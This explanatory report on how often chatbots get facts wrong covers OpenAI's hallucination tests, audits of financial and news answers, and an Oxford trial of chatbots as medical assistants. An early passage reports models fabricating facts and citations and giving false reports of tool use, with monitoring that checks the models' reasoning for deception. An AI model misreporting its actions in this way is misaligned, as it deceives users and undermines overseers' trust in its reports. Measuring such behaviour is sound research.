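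OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra improved most at very low reasoning settings, where the model answers quickly. It later reported that the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also made substantially fewer errors than their GPT-5.6 counterparts. These results don't directly cover GPT-6.2, which OpenAI has since added to ChatGPT.

Some of GPT-6 Sol's improvement may come from shorter answers. On HealthBench, a test of health questions, its answers were about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which by itself would lower the response error rate. Astra's answers on that test were about as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so brevity is less likely to explain its gains.

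To approximate ordinary use, OpenAI replays past conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took a random sample of text-only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use of their data. Sol wrote a new final answer to each, and another model checked Sol's written reasoning for misbehaviour. OpenAI calls the rate of fabricated facts very low, but says the judging model is less precise in this category. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, a similar check of real traffic found deception in 1.6% of cases, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Deception here included fabricated facts and citations, as well as other behaviour, such as false reports of tool use.

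This kind of check can catch a model whose reasoning shows that it is making something up, but if a model has learned a wrong date, its reasoning won't show the error. A model could therefore have a very low rate of fabrication and a much higher rate of plain mistakes.

### An outside test of financial questions

In September 2026, the British company Saturn reported that chatbots got most financial questions wrong. Its report, *Artificial Authority* (2026), covers 18 models and 121 questions on subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings. Saturn asked each question five times and collected more than 10,000 responses, according to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026). Across the 17 models still in service, 57% of the answers failed.

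This is compatible with GPT-5.2's hallucination rate of under 1% on finance and tax, because OpenAI counts false statements, while Saturn failed any answer that wasn't both correct and complete. An answer had to include every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. A chatbot that replied "ask a financial adviser" to everything would fail all of Saturn's questions, even though its error rate by OpenAI's method would be 0%.

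Under a strict standard like this, even fairly good answers can often fail. Suppose a question has ten required points and a chatbot has a 92% chance of getting each one right. It would get all ten right only about 43% of the time (0.92^10), which is also the average pass rate in Saturn's study.

Omissions accounted for most of the failures. Saturn classed 37.1% of them as incomplete in ways that its other categories didn't cover, and another 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules made up 6.1% and outdated guidance 2.3%. If each failed answer belongs to only one category, about 32% of all answers failed because of omissions, about 3.5% because of an invented rule and about 1.3% because of outdated guidance. About 21% failed for other reasons, which include miscalculations but also missing risk warnings. So the share of answers that failed because they contained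 something false was probably between 5% and 25%, which is a lot for financial advice but well below the 57% that failed overall.

Some of the omissions could be harmful, though. Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* describes advice to pay off the debts with the highest interest first. This is often sensible, but someone who follows it and falls behind on rent or council tax could face eviction or a visit from bailiffs. OpenAI's grader could still mark every sentence of such an answer as true. Other answers were false. One from Claude included a made-up rule that graduates could stop repaying their student loans if they moved abroad, and a pension tax error by Claude Haiku 4.5 could have cost a saver £17,500.

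The questions and models also differ from OpenAI's. Saturn's hard questions combined several tax rules with precise figures, and the models passed 12% of them. They passed 54% of the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation. OpenAI's finance prompts for GPT-5.2 came from real conversations, and many of those were presumably simpler. The 57% is an average over models from several companies. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 82% of the time, and the best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, failed 39%. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%.

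The most relevant result for ChatGPT's free users is GPT-5.6 Luna's. Actuarial Post gives its failure rate as 58%, and Randall gives 56% for Luna at its "max" setting. OpenAI was running two versions of Luna at the time, the August one in ordinary chats and the July one in its coding and work products. The name alone therefore doesn't identify the version most people use.

Saturn has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI software to financial advice firms. *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reported in July that the company planned to launch a new product in September, the month the study came out. Saturn's chief executive used the findings to call for regulation of AI advice. The failures are still real, but Saturn wrote the pass criteria, and a longer list of required points would have produced a higher failure rate.

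### Can OpenAI grade itself?

OpenAI has the opposite interest, and it chooses the prompts, the grader, the models to compare and the results to publish. The August card covered all three sets, but the main hallucination tests in the July and September cards covered only the user-flagged one. Outsiders can't easily repeat the tests because the prompts come from users' conversations. However, OpenAI does publish some unflattering results, such as the sharp rise in answers about missing images.

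OpenAI acknowledges that the models it uses for grading can make mistakes. Its grader flagged only 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims in total, so it can't be wrongly flagging 5% of correct claims. As the earlier grading example showed, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber real errors when errors are rare. Missed errors are harder to rule out. If the grader missed half of the wrong claims and raised no false alarms, the true error rate would be 1.6%. It might well miss errors that it shares with the model it is grading, for example because both learned the same misconception or found the same unreliable web page. Having people check a random sample of the answers, including those the grader passed, would help show how many errors it misses.

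Grading mistakes can make OpenAI's progress look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose the actual share of claims that are wrong falls from 2% to 0.8%, a cut of 60%, and the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of correct claims both times. The reported rate then falls from about 2.5% to 1.3%, a cut of only 48%. Errors the grader misses would exaggerate progress if newer models' mistakes were harder to spot, which is plausible because a better model makes fewer obvious ones.

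Outside evidence supports the general trend, since OpenAI's models also improved greatly on the original AA-Omniscience questions, which the company neither wrote nor graded.

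## Questions about the news and about false claims in circulation

OpenAI measured a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 on current events when web search was on. Outside auditors who test chatbots on the news report failure rates from 7% to 90%, mostly because they ask different questions and count different things as failures. Their 2026 tests suggest the better chatbots get most straightforward news questions right and correct most of the false claims users ask about. But a long answer about politics or breaking news often contains at least one error.

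About a fifth of Britons use AI to get news, according to an Ofcom survey reported in Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026).

### A study by 22 broadcasters

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest audits, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025). In May and June of that year, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. All the broadcasters used the same 30 core questions, which came from real audiences, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "Is Türkiye in the EU?" Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

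Journalists at the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers on five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotes
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims
- whether the answer keeps opinion apart from fact
- editorializing, meaning whether the answer adds a point of view that the cited source doesn't contain
- context, meaning whether a non-expert would get a complete picture

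The journalists rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%.

| | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
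| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The 45% is the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind, but a headline on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, treated it as an error rate. Of every 100 answers, 20 had a significant accuracy problem, another 25 had a significant problem of some other kind, 36 had only lesser problems, and 19 had none. So more than half of the 45 had no significant accuracy problem, though some may have contained small errors.

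Gemini came last, at 76%, because of its sourcing. All four chatbots did about equally badly on accuracy, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of answers. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%.

An answer could fail on sourcing, even if it was true, because it cited no source, its source didn't support the claim, or nobody could verify where the claim came from. Asking for a particular broadcaster's material probably made the sourcing worse. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted one of the station's satirical segments as if it were news, and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. Gemini would have been less likely to use the segment if it hadn't been asked for the station's material.

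But many of the accuracy problems were plain mistakes. Pope Francis died in April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Two NASA astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days when a Portuguese broadcaster asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Gemini called this a misconception and suggested that the user might have got it from science fiction films.

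The chatbots also misquoted people. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity apparently made up two quotes and altered a third.

The broadcasters found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers, more than three times the 5.8% that OpenAI reported for major errors by GPT-5.2. But the broadcasters tested an older model, since free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o at the time, and they asked only about the news.

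They also found large differences between questions. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which had changed quickly after the disaster, and 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Some questions have no agreed answer. Answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had significant issues 40% of the time, and a journalist could mark one down for poor context or for presenting opinion as fact, even if every date and name in it was right. A different mix of questions would have given a very different overall figure.

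#### Change over time

The BBC had run a similar test by itself in December 2024, so its own results give some idea of the trend. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, which is probably too large a drop to be chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance, because the BBC rated only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

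ChatGPT's accuracy didn't improve, but both rounds tested GPT-4o. The first round also used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones. The comparison may therefore understate how much the technology had improved.

The EBU doesn't seem to have published a later round. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures. Those figures describe products whose models have since changed several times, so they are poor evidence of how often today's chatbots get the news wrong.

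#### The broadcasters' interests

Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and the EBU and BBC are fairly open about this. They warn that AI answers may draw people away from news sites, and they want prominent links to their content and more control over how AI companies use it. Their journalists therefore have a reason to be strict, above all about sourcing, because a broadcaster can lose a visitor when a link is missing. This gives little reason to doubt the mistakes they reported that anyone can check, such as naming the wrong pope.

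Reuters asked the companies to comment on the findings. The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, which draws on the Reuters report, cites the companies' earlier statements. A statement on Gemini's website welcomed feedback, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were trying to solve the problem of hallucinations.

### News questions in 2026

Chatbots did much better in a test with short, factual questions. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six models, with web search on, 150 new questions a day for two weeks in February 2026. An AI model wrote the questions, each with five possible answers, from that day's BBC articles in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, and three other models scored above 90%. GPT-5 got 85% and the older GPT-4o-mini 69%.

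The multiple-choice format made these questions easier. When the researchers repeated the test on one day's questions without the options, the best systems scored 11 to 13 percentage points lower, which would put them at roughly 80%. The options evidently contained strong clues. With search off, models still picked the right one 51% to 61% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, even though the events had happened after their training data ended.

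Most of the mistakes happened during the search. In over 70% of the 1,497 wrong answers, the model either found nothing relevant or relied on a page about the same topic that gave different facts. When it found the right page, it almost always gave the right answer.

Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The models read Hindi well, but their searches often led to English pages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, gives the example of a question about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%. The model found an English-language industry site that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%.

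The test counted this as an error because the answer differed from the BBC's article, but that doesn't establish which figure is true. The test's reliance on the BBC may also explain some of Grok's 10-point lead over GPT-5. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from collecting its articles without permission. GPT-5 and Claude almost never cited it, while Grok cited it in 28.5% of its answers, so Grok may have had better access to the pages that supplied the answers.

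#### Forum AI's election questions

Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, reported much worse results in May 2026 after asking ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about US elections contained at least one factual error, according to *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Star. Grok had the highest rate, nearly 52%. If each chatbot answered the same number of election questions, the other three averaged about 31%.

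The 36% is a response error rate, so it doesn't mean that a third of what these chatbots say about elections is false. If each answer contained twenty claims and errors were independent, a claim error rate of only 2.2% would produce that figure. With ten claims per answer, the rate would have to be about 4.4%. Either rate would be well above OpenAI's 0.8% for GPT-5.2.

Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which it built with advice from experts in foreign affairs and geopolitics. The grader's mistakes can add up in long answers. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of correct claims, it would mark about 18% of entirely correct twenty-claim answers as containing an error. Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data. The other three companies didn't comment.

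Forum AI also reported that 90% of election answers failed on at least one of accuracy, political bias or choice of sources. Readers can learn very little about accuracy from this figure, because an entirely true answer could still fail for citing a source that Forum AI considered poor. The choice of sources does deserve attention, however, because the chatbots cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times in 35% of answers to foreign policy questions.

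Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that chatbots had an error rate of 44% on breaking news and 26% on questions that don't depend on recent events. The rate also varied by topic, from 27% for prices and tariffs to 45% for Iran and war powers.

Forum AI also reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. This may simply be because such answers are longer. Either way, a polished answer with many links isn't safer to accept unchecked.

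#### Answers that change from day to day

Most audits ask each question once or over a few days, so they can't show whether a chatbot would give the same answer next week. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. It published its first results in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its fact checkers rated answers to 22 questions on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

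Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers gave outdated figures or policies as current. Several also gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones, so someone in Scotland could get a rule that applies only in England.

Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, but they are a problem for both users and auditors. A chatbot that gets a question wrong one day in five has an 80% chance of passing a test that asks it once. A user who asks on the wrong day gets a wrong answer that looks just like the right one. Answers can change because of randomness in how the model writes, or because web search may turn up different pages on different days. They may also change because the facts have changed, so an auditor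 has to check the facts again before calling a chatbot inconsistent.

### Questions that contain a false claim

A user who has heard something false or misremembers a story may ask a question that contains a mistake. The chatbot then has to notice the mistake as well as find the facts. Suzgun and colleagues tested this by changing one detail in some of their American and Canadian news questions, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four models got 88% to 96% of the ordinary questions right. On the altered questions, Grok 4 got 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%.

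Chatbots often noticed a false detail in a question but still answered wrongly. Stanford HAI reports that Gemini 3 Pro, in its reasoning, flagged 80% of the false details in the questions but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time. Grok flagged just 59%, yet its searches often led it to the correct facts. The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem, because a chatbot that writes freely can correct the question before answering it. Still, it is safer to ask whether something happened than why it happened.

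#### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, regularly tests chatbots with false claims that are circulating online. NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the chatbots stopped declining to answer. In the table, the share corrected and the last row are derived from NewsGuard's figures.

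| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated it, as a share of questions answered | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots spread false claims almost twice as often as in 2024, but they also corrected them more often. The EBU and BBC note that NewsGuard linked web search to the disappearance of refusals. If the chatbots handled the other 69% of questions just as they did in 2024, they got 14 right and 17 wrong out of the 31 questions per hundred that they used to decline. On that assumption, the refusals in 2024 had some justification, because the chatbots were more likely to get those questions wrong than right.

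Whether this counts as progress depends on how much worse a false answer is than a refusal. NewsGuard's broader fail rate, which counts a refusal as a failure, fell from 49% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. The chatbots' net score under AA-Omniscience's method would have barely changed, going from 33 to 30.

The 35% figure applies only to questions about false claims. In the Euronews article *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, Desmarais (2025) reported it as false information in one of every three answers. That would be right only if people asked chatbots exclusively about false claims.

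By August 2026 the figure for Western chatbots was lower. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, reported that ten of these chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 24% of the time, compared with 53% for seven Chinese chatbots. The fall from 35% in the 2025 audit suggests improvement, but that audit wasn't limited to claims that favour China, so the two figures measure somewhat different things.

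NewsGuard says the gap between Chinese and Western chatbots comes mainly from refusals, as the Chinese ones often decline to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal leaves a false claim unchallenged, which is presumably what a censor wants when the claim favours China, but it doesn't give the user a new false belief. The 53% therefore doesn't mean that Chinese chatbots repeat Chinese propaganda half the time.

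NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It sells ratings and data about false claims, and AI companies can use this product to train their models and add safeguards. A high failure rate helps sell it. NewsGuard also chooses which claims to test, and a set of obscure recent hoaxes would produce more failures than a set of famous old ones.

### Chatbots against search engines

A 24% failure rate is hard to judge without a comparison to search engines, which people would probably use instead and which can also lead to false claims. The American public broadcaster NPR compared the two, with NewsGuard's help, in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. The researchers took 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026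 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

One story concerned a historic monastery in Kyiv that Russia shelled in June 2026. Accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. The researchers asked, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" All six chatbots pointed out that the premise was false. Gemini added that the claim "stems from a Russian disinformation campaign".

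Other questions produced worse answers. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point* and described its supposed report. The magazine had published no such story. The claim came from a fake *Le Point* video that pro-Russian sites had spread. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph and at the end that it couldn't find official confirmation.

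NPR checked whether each answer began by correcting the claim, whether it analysed the claim or its source accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunk, one that did none counted as a complete failure, and any other counted as muddled. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They failed completely in 12 of 180 answers, or about 7%, according to the counts in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The remaining answers, about 18%, were muddled.

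The search engines failed 18 times out of 120, or 15%. NPR counted a failure only if every relevant link on the first page of results repeated the falsehood uncritically. The test is generous to search engines, because one good link was enough to pass. Someone who reads only the top result could easily find the falsehood repeated more than 15% of the time.

The comparison may also be biased against search engines, because one of the four tested was Russia's Yandex, which few Americans use and which may well rank Kremlin-aligned sites higher. If Yandex accounted for ten of the 18 failures, the other three engines failed only 8 times out of 90, or about 9%, close to the chatbots' 7%. The test also used only 15 stories, so a few unusual ones could have changed the result. The test is good evidence that chatbots are no worse than search engines at this task, but weaker evidence that they are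 better.

The AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results did worse than both. They debunked most of the false claims but left them unchallenged more often than the search links did. Google's summaries were usually correct, while Microsoft Bing's usually weren't. Advice to trust or distrust "AI answers" is therefore too broad, since the same search page can contain a poor AI summary above good links.

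Google objected to the method. Its spokesperson said that questions like these are rare and that many of the responses counted as failures gave useful context and links. The first point is fair, because a 25% rate of muddled or failed answers to questions about state propaganda is weak evidence about ordinary news questions. The second is less convincing in cases like the Meta AI answer, where many readers would stop before they reached the warning. Microsoft said that it encourages users to check sources, and Bing no longer produces a summary for the failed queries that NPR sent it.

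#### When reliable sources are scarce

Chatbots that search the web depend on someone having published the correct facts. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, who found that models rejected 93% of false stories covered by at least one certified fact-checker and 76% of the rest. Part of the difference may be because fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims that can be disproved.

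A published fact check doesn't always stop chatbots from getting a claim wrong. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. The chatbots gave false information both before and after the charity published its own articles about those images and claims. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* later described the result as dozens of major errors. No chatbot repeated the main false claims in the benchmark Full Fact ran afterwards, but most of its questions were about public policy and settled facts, which seem to be much easier for chatbots than new fakes.

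Chatbots can also go wrong by relying on poor sources. In the NPR test, Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Anthropic replied that it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed or when a source may have a particular viewpoint. ChatGPT did this well in one answer about a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, warning that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media.

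The language of the question may matter too. NPR and NewsGuard asked all their questions in English. According to NPR, a study in *Nature* found that models gave more positive answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese, apparently because state-controlled media make up so much of the Chinese text online.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he often starts with a chatbot when he researches an unfamiliar subject. It can, for example, find a correction in a language he doesn't read. He recommends asking the chatbot to take a second look at the evidence and the sources, which he says usually gives a better answer. Repeating the question is less useful, since a chatbot that has found a bad page may find it again.

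Checking the linked pages is still worthwhile. NPR cites a study of Google's AI summaries in which about one in nine factual claims had no support in the cited sources. Only a small fraction of those were fabricated, so an unsupported claim is usually a reason to look further, not proof that it is false.

### How the definition of failure changes the result

A chatbot's failure rate can vary widely depending on what counts as a failure. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies disinformation, tested chatbots on questions about voting in the 2026 US midterms. It found that 29% of the answers to its general English questions were flawed: 16% of the answers were only incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated, and 6% were inaccurate. The failure rate is therefore 29% if every flaw counts, 12% if only outdated and inaccurate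 answers count, and 6% if only inaccurate answers do.

The other audits leave the same choice. The table gives a broad and a narrow count from each.

| | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | 45% with any significant issue | 20% with a significant accuracy problem |
| Forum AI, election answers, 2026 | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources | 36% with at least one factual error |
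| ISD, voting questions, 2026 | 29% incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 6% inaccurate |
| NPR, state propaganda, 2026 | About 25% not fully debunked | 7% not challenged at all |

Even the narrow counts don't measure the same thing. Forum AI counted any answer with at least one error, such as a wrong vote total in an otherwise good answer. NPR checked only the central claim, so a chatbot could debunk the monastery story, get the year of the monastery's founding wrong and still pass. NPR's 7% would almost certainly have been much higher under Forum AI's standard.

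Much of the remaining difference comes from the questions. ISD and Forum AI both asked about American elections in 2026, but ISD asked about practical matters such as deadlines and proof of identity, which have official answers that a search can find. Forum AI asked about politics more widely, and answers to those questions tend to include more claims about recent events and who said what.

An incomplete answer can do as much harm as a false one. A voter may miss the registration deadline if an otherwise accurate explanation of how to register leaves it out. For that voter, ISD's 29% is closer to the relevant figure than its 6%. The omissions mostly don't matter to someone who only wants the election date, but two answers from the model Muse Spark got the date wrong, giving 4 November instead of 3 November.

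Accuracy also varied widely between chatbots. In ISD's test, 89% of GPT-5.5's answers were accurate, specific and complete, compared with 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 61% for Muse Spark. An average across products can therefore misstate the risk of using a particular one.

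## Members of the public asking chatbots about their health

People who ask a chatbot about a medical problem have to describe it well enough to get a useful answer, and then decide what to do. In a study led by the University of Oxford, three language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when researchers gave them full written descriptions of medical cases. When members of the public worked through the same cases with the same models, fewer than 35% of their final answers named one. People who used search engines and other everyday sources did better than those who used the models.

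### The Oxford trial

Between August and October 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, published as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient. They chose which healthcare service they needed (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance) and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice.

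Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know what the three had decided, listed the conditions they would consider. A participant's answer about conditions counted as right if it named at least one from the four doctors' combined list. The scenarios also included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

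The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one on Meta's Llama 3 and one on Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. For comparison, the researchers gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models.

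| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group (estimated) | About 47% | About 43% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' answers named one, about 47% of the control group's did. The estimate for the level of care is the average over all four groups, which didn't differ significantly.

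An accurate model therefore doesn't ensure an accurate outcome. But the models were only really accurate at naming conditions. They identified the right level of care 56% of the time on average, and Llama 3 by itself did only slightly better at this than the people using it, a difference that could be due to chance. The level of care is arguably more important than the condition, because a patient who goes to the emergency department with the wrong condition in mind will still see a doctor. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

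### Where the information was lost

One scenario described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, with the warning signs of a sudden, severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Two participants who described this case to GPT-4o got opposite advice, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. One wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and got advice to seek emergency care because it could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage. The other got a reply that it might be a migraine or tension headache, with a suggestion to take painkillers and rest in a dark, quiet room.

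StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand statistics blog, points out that the second participant hadn't mentioned the sudden onset. GPT-4o could have learned this detail, which was in the scenario, by asking how the headache had started, but it went straight to advice. A grader checking the reply for false claims might find none, since these symptoms can also occur with a migraine, but someone who followed the advice could have stayed in bed with a brain haemorrhage.

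StatsChat defends blaming a chatbot for something the user left out, because learning what to ask is an important part of a doctor's training. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes a similar argument about medical benchmarks, which usually present a case that someone has already put in order. It calls the difference between such a case and what a patient first types the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study it cites of 80 new outpatients, doctors using only the referral letter and the history reached a diagnosis that agreed with the final one in 66 cases.

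The headache case was extreme, but users often left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model, and the other nine did not.

In the trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, or about 69% on average, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. Part of this drop may be because the researchers explicitly asked the models for conditions, whereas a user who asks only what to do may get sensible advice that doesn't name one.

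Even more accuracy was lost after the models had answered. Fewer than 34.5% of final answers named a relevant condition, so when the chatbot had mentioned one, people left it out at least about half the time. Choosing was hard because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those suggestions were right. Participants listed 1.3 conditions on average, of which 39% were right, barely better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

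The scoring made this loss look somewhat worse than it was. Participants weren't penalized for naming wrong conditions, so anyone who listed every condition the chatbot mentioned would have been correct about 69% of the time. Most people narrowed the list instead, which is reasonable with medical advice, but they often dropped the right condition.

Both the users and the chatbots made other mistakes. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could tell them. One explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". In two of the 30 conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. One chatbot recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency number, though all the participants were in the UK.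 Some users steered the conversation away from a model's mistakes.

### The comparison with web search

Someone who feels ill late at night usually can't ask a doctor, so the alternatives to a chatbot are a web search or no advice. Defenders of chatbots can fairly object that comparing users with a model given all the details of a case sets too high a standard. Even if a lot of information is lost between the user and the chatbot, using one could still be better than searching Google.

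The control group provides a test of this argument, and these chatbots did not pass the test. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that most people in that group typed the symptoms into Google or another search engine. The control group was more likely than the chatbot users to name a relevant condition, and to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. The groups did about equally well at judging the level of care needed. But with 600 responses in each group, chance could produce a gap of five or six percentage points, so the trial could have missed a small advantage for either group.

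The trial is less informative about how chatbots compare with no advice, because the control group, which StatsChat describes as unaided, could look up anything they liked. Bean and colleagues write on their project website that people are better off using online searches or their own judgment. Their results support the claim about searches, at least for naming conditions, better than the claim about judgment. No group had to rely on judgment alone, so a chatbot might be much better than no advice, or no better.

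British participants also had an unusually good alternative in the NHS website, and a web search may be less helpful in countries without such a well-known public source. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that search results can emphasize severe or unlikely conditions and make people more anxious, while a chatbot can tailor its explanation and answer follow-up questions. The trial's two main outcomes don't measure these differences.

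It is also hard to know how well the results apply to real illness, because participants were paid £2.25 to pretend to be patients. Someone with a real headache has more reason to describe it fully, and can answer questions about symptoms that a written scenario leaves out. But they may also be frightened, or in too much pain to type much. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions with familiar symptoms, and they say the results might differ for rare ones.

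### Newer models

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are several generations old. Current models know more medicine, but extra knowledge alone wouldn't have helped much in this trial, since the old models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full case. A newer model might ask good enough questions to mention a relevant condition in 95% of conversations with the public, up from 69%. If people still kept it in their final answer only half the time, about 47% of them would name one, roughly the same as the control group without a chatbot. To do clearly better, the model would also have to make clear which of its suggestions mattered most. Newer models may well be better at this too, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will carry over to real users.

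A much larger trial could help settle this. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registry entry from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, describes a study of 6,360 people who used either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models, V3 or R1. Each participant read one of 48 short cases and guessed the cause and the level of care needed, first without help and then after using the assigned tool. The unaided guesses provide a baseline that the Oxford trial lacked. The researchers excluded anyone who finished in under three minutes with a search engine or under six minutes with the chatbot. This could leave more hurried people in the search group, which may complicate the comparison between the tools. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

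Another trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, is still recruiting. It tests a structured chatbot interface meant to fix the two problems seen in the Oxford study, incomplete descriptions of symptoms and poor interpretation of the advice. The control group gets a standard chatbot, so the trial should show whether better design helps even if the underlying model stays the same.

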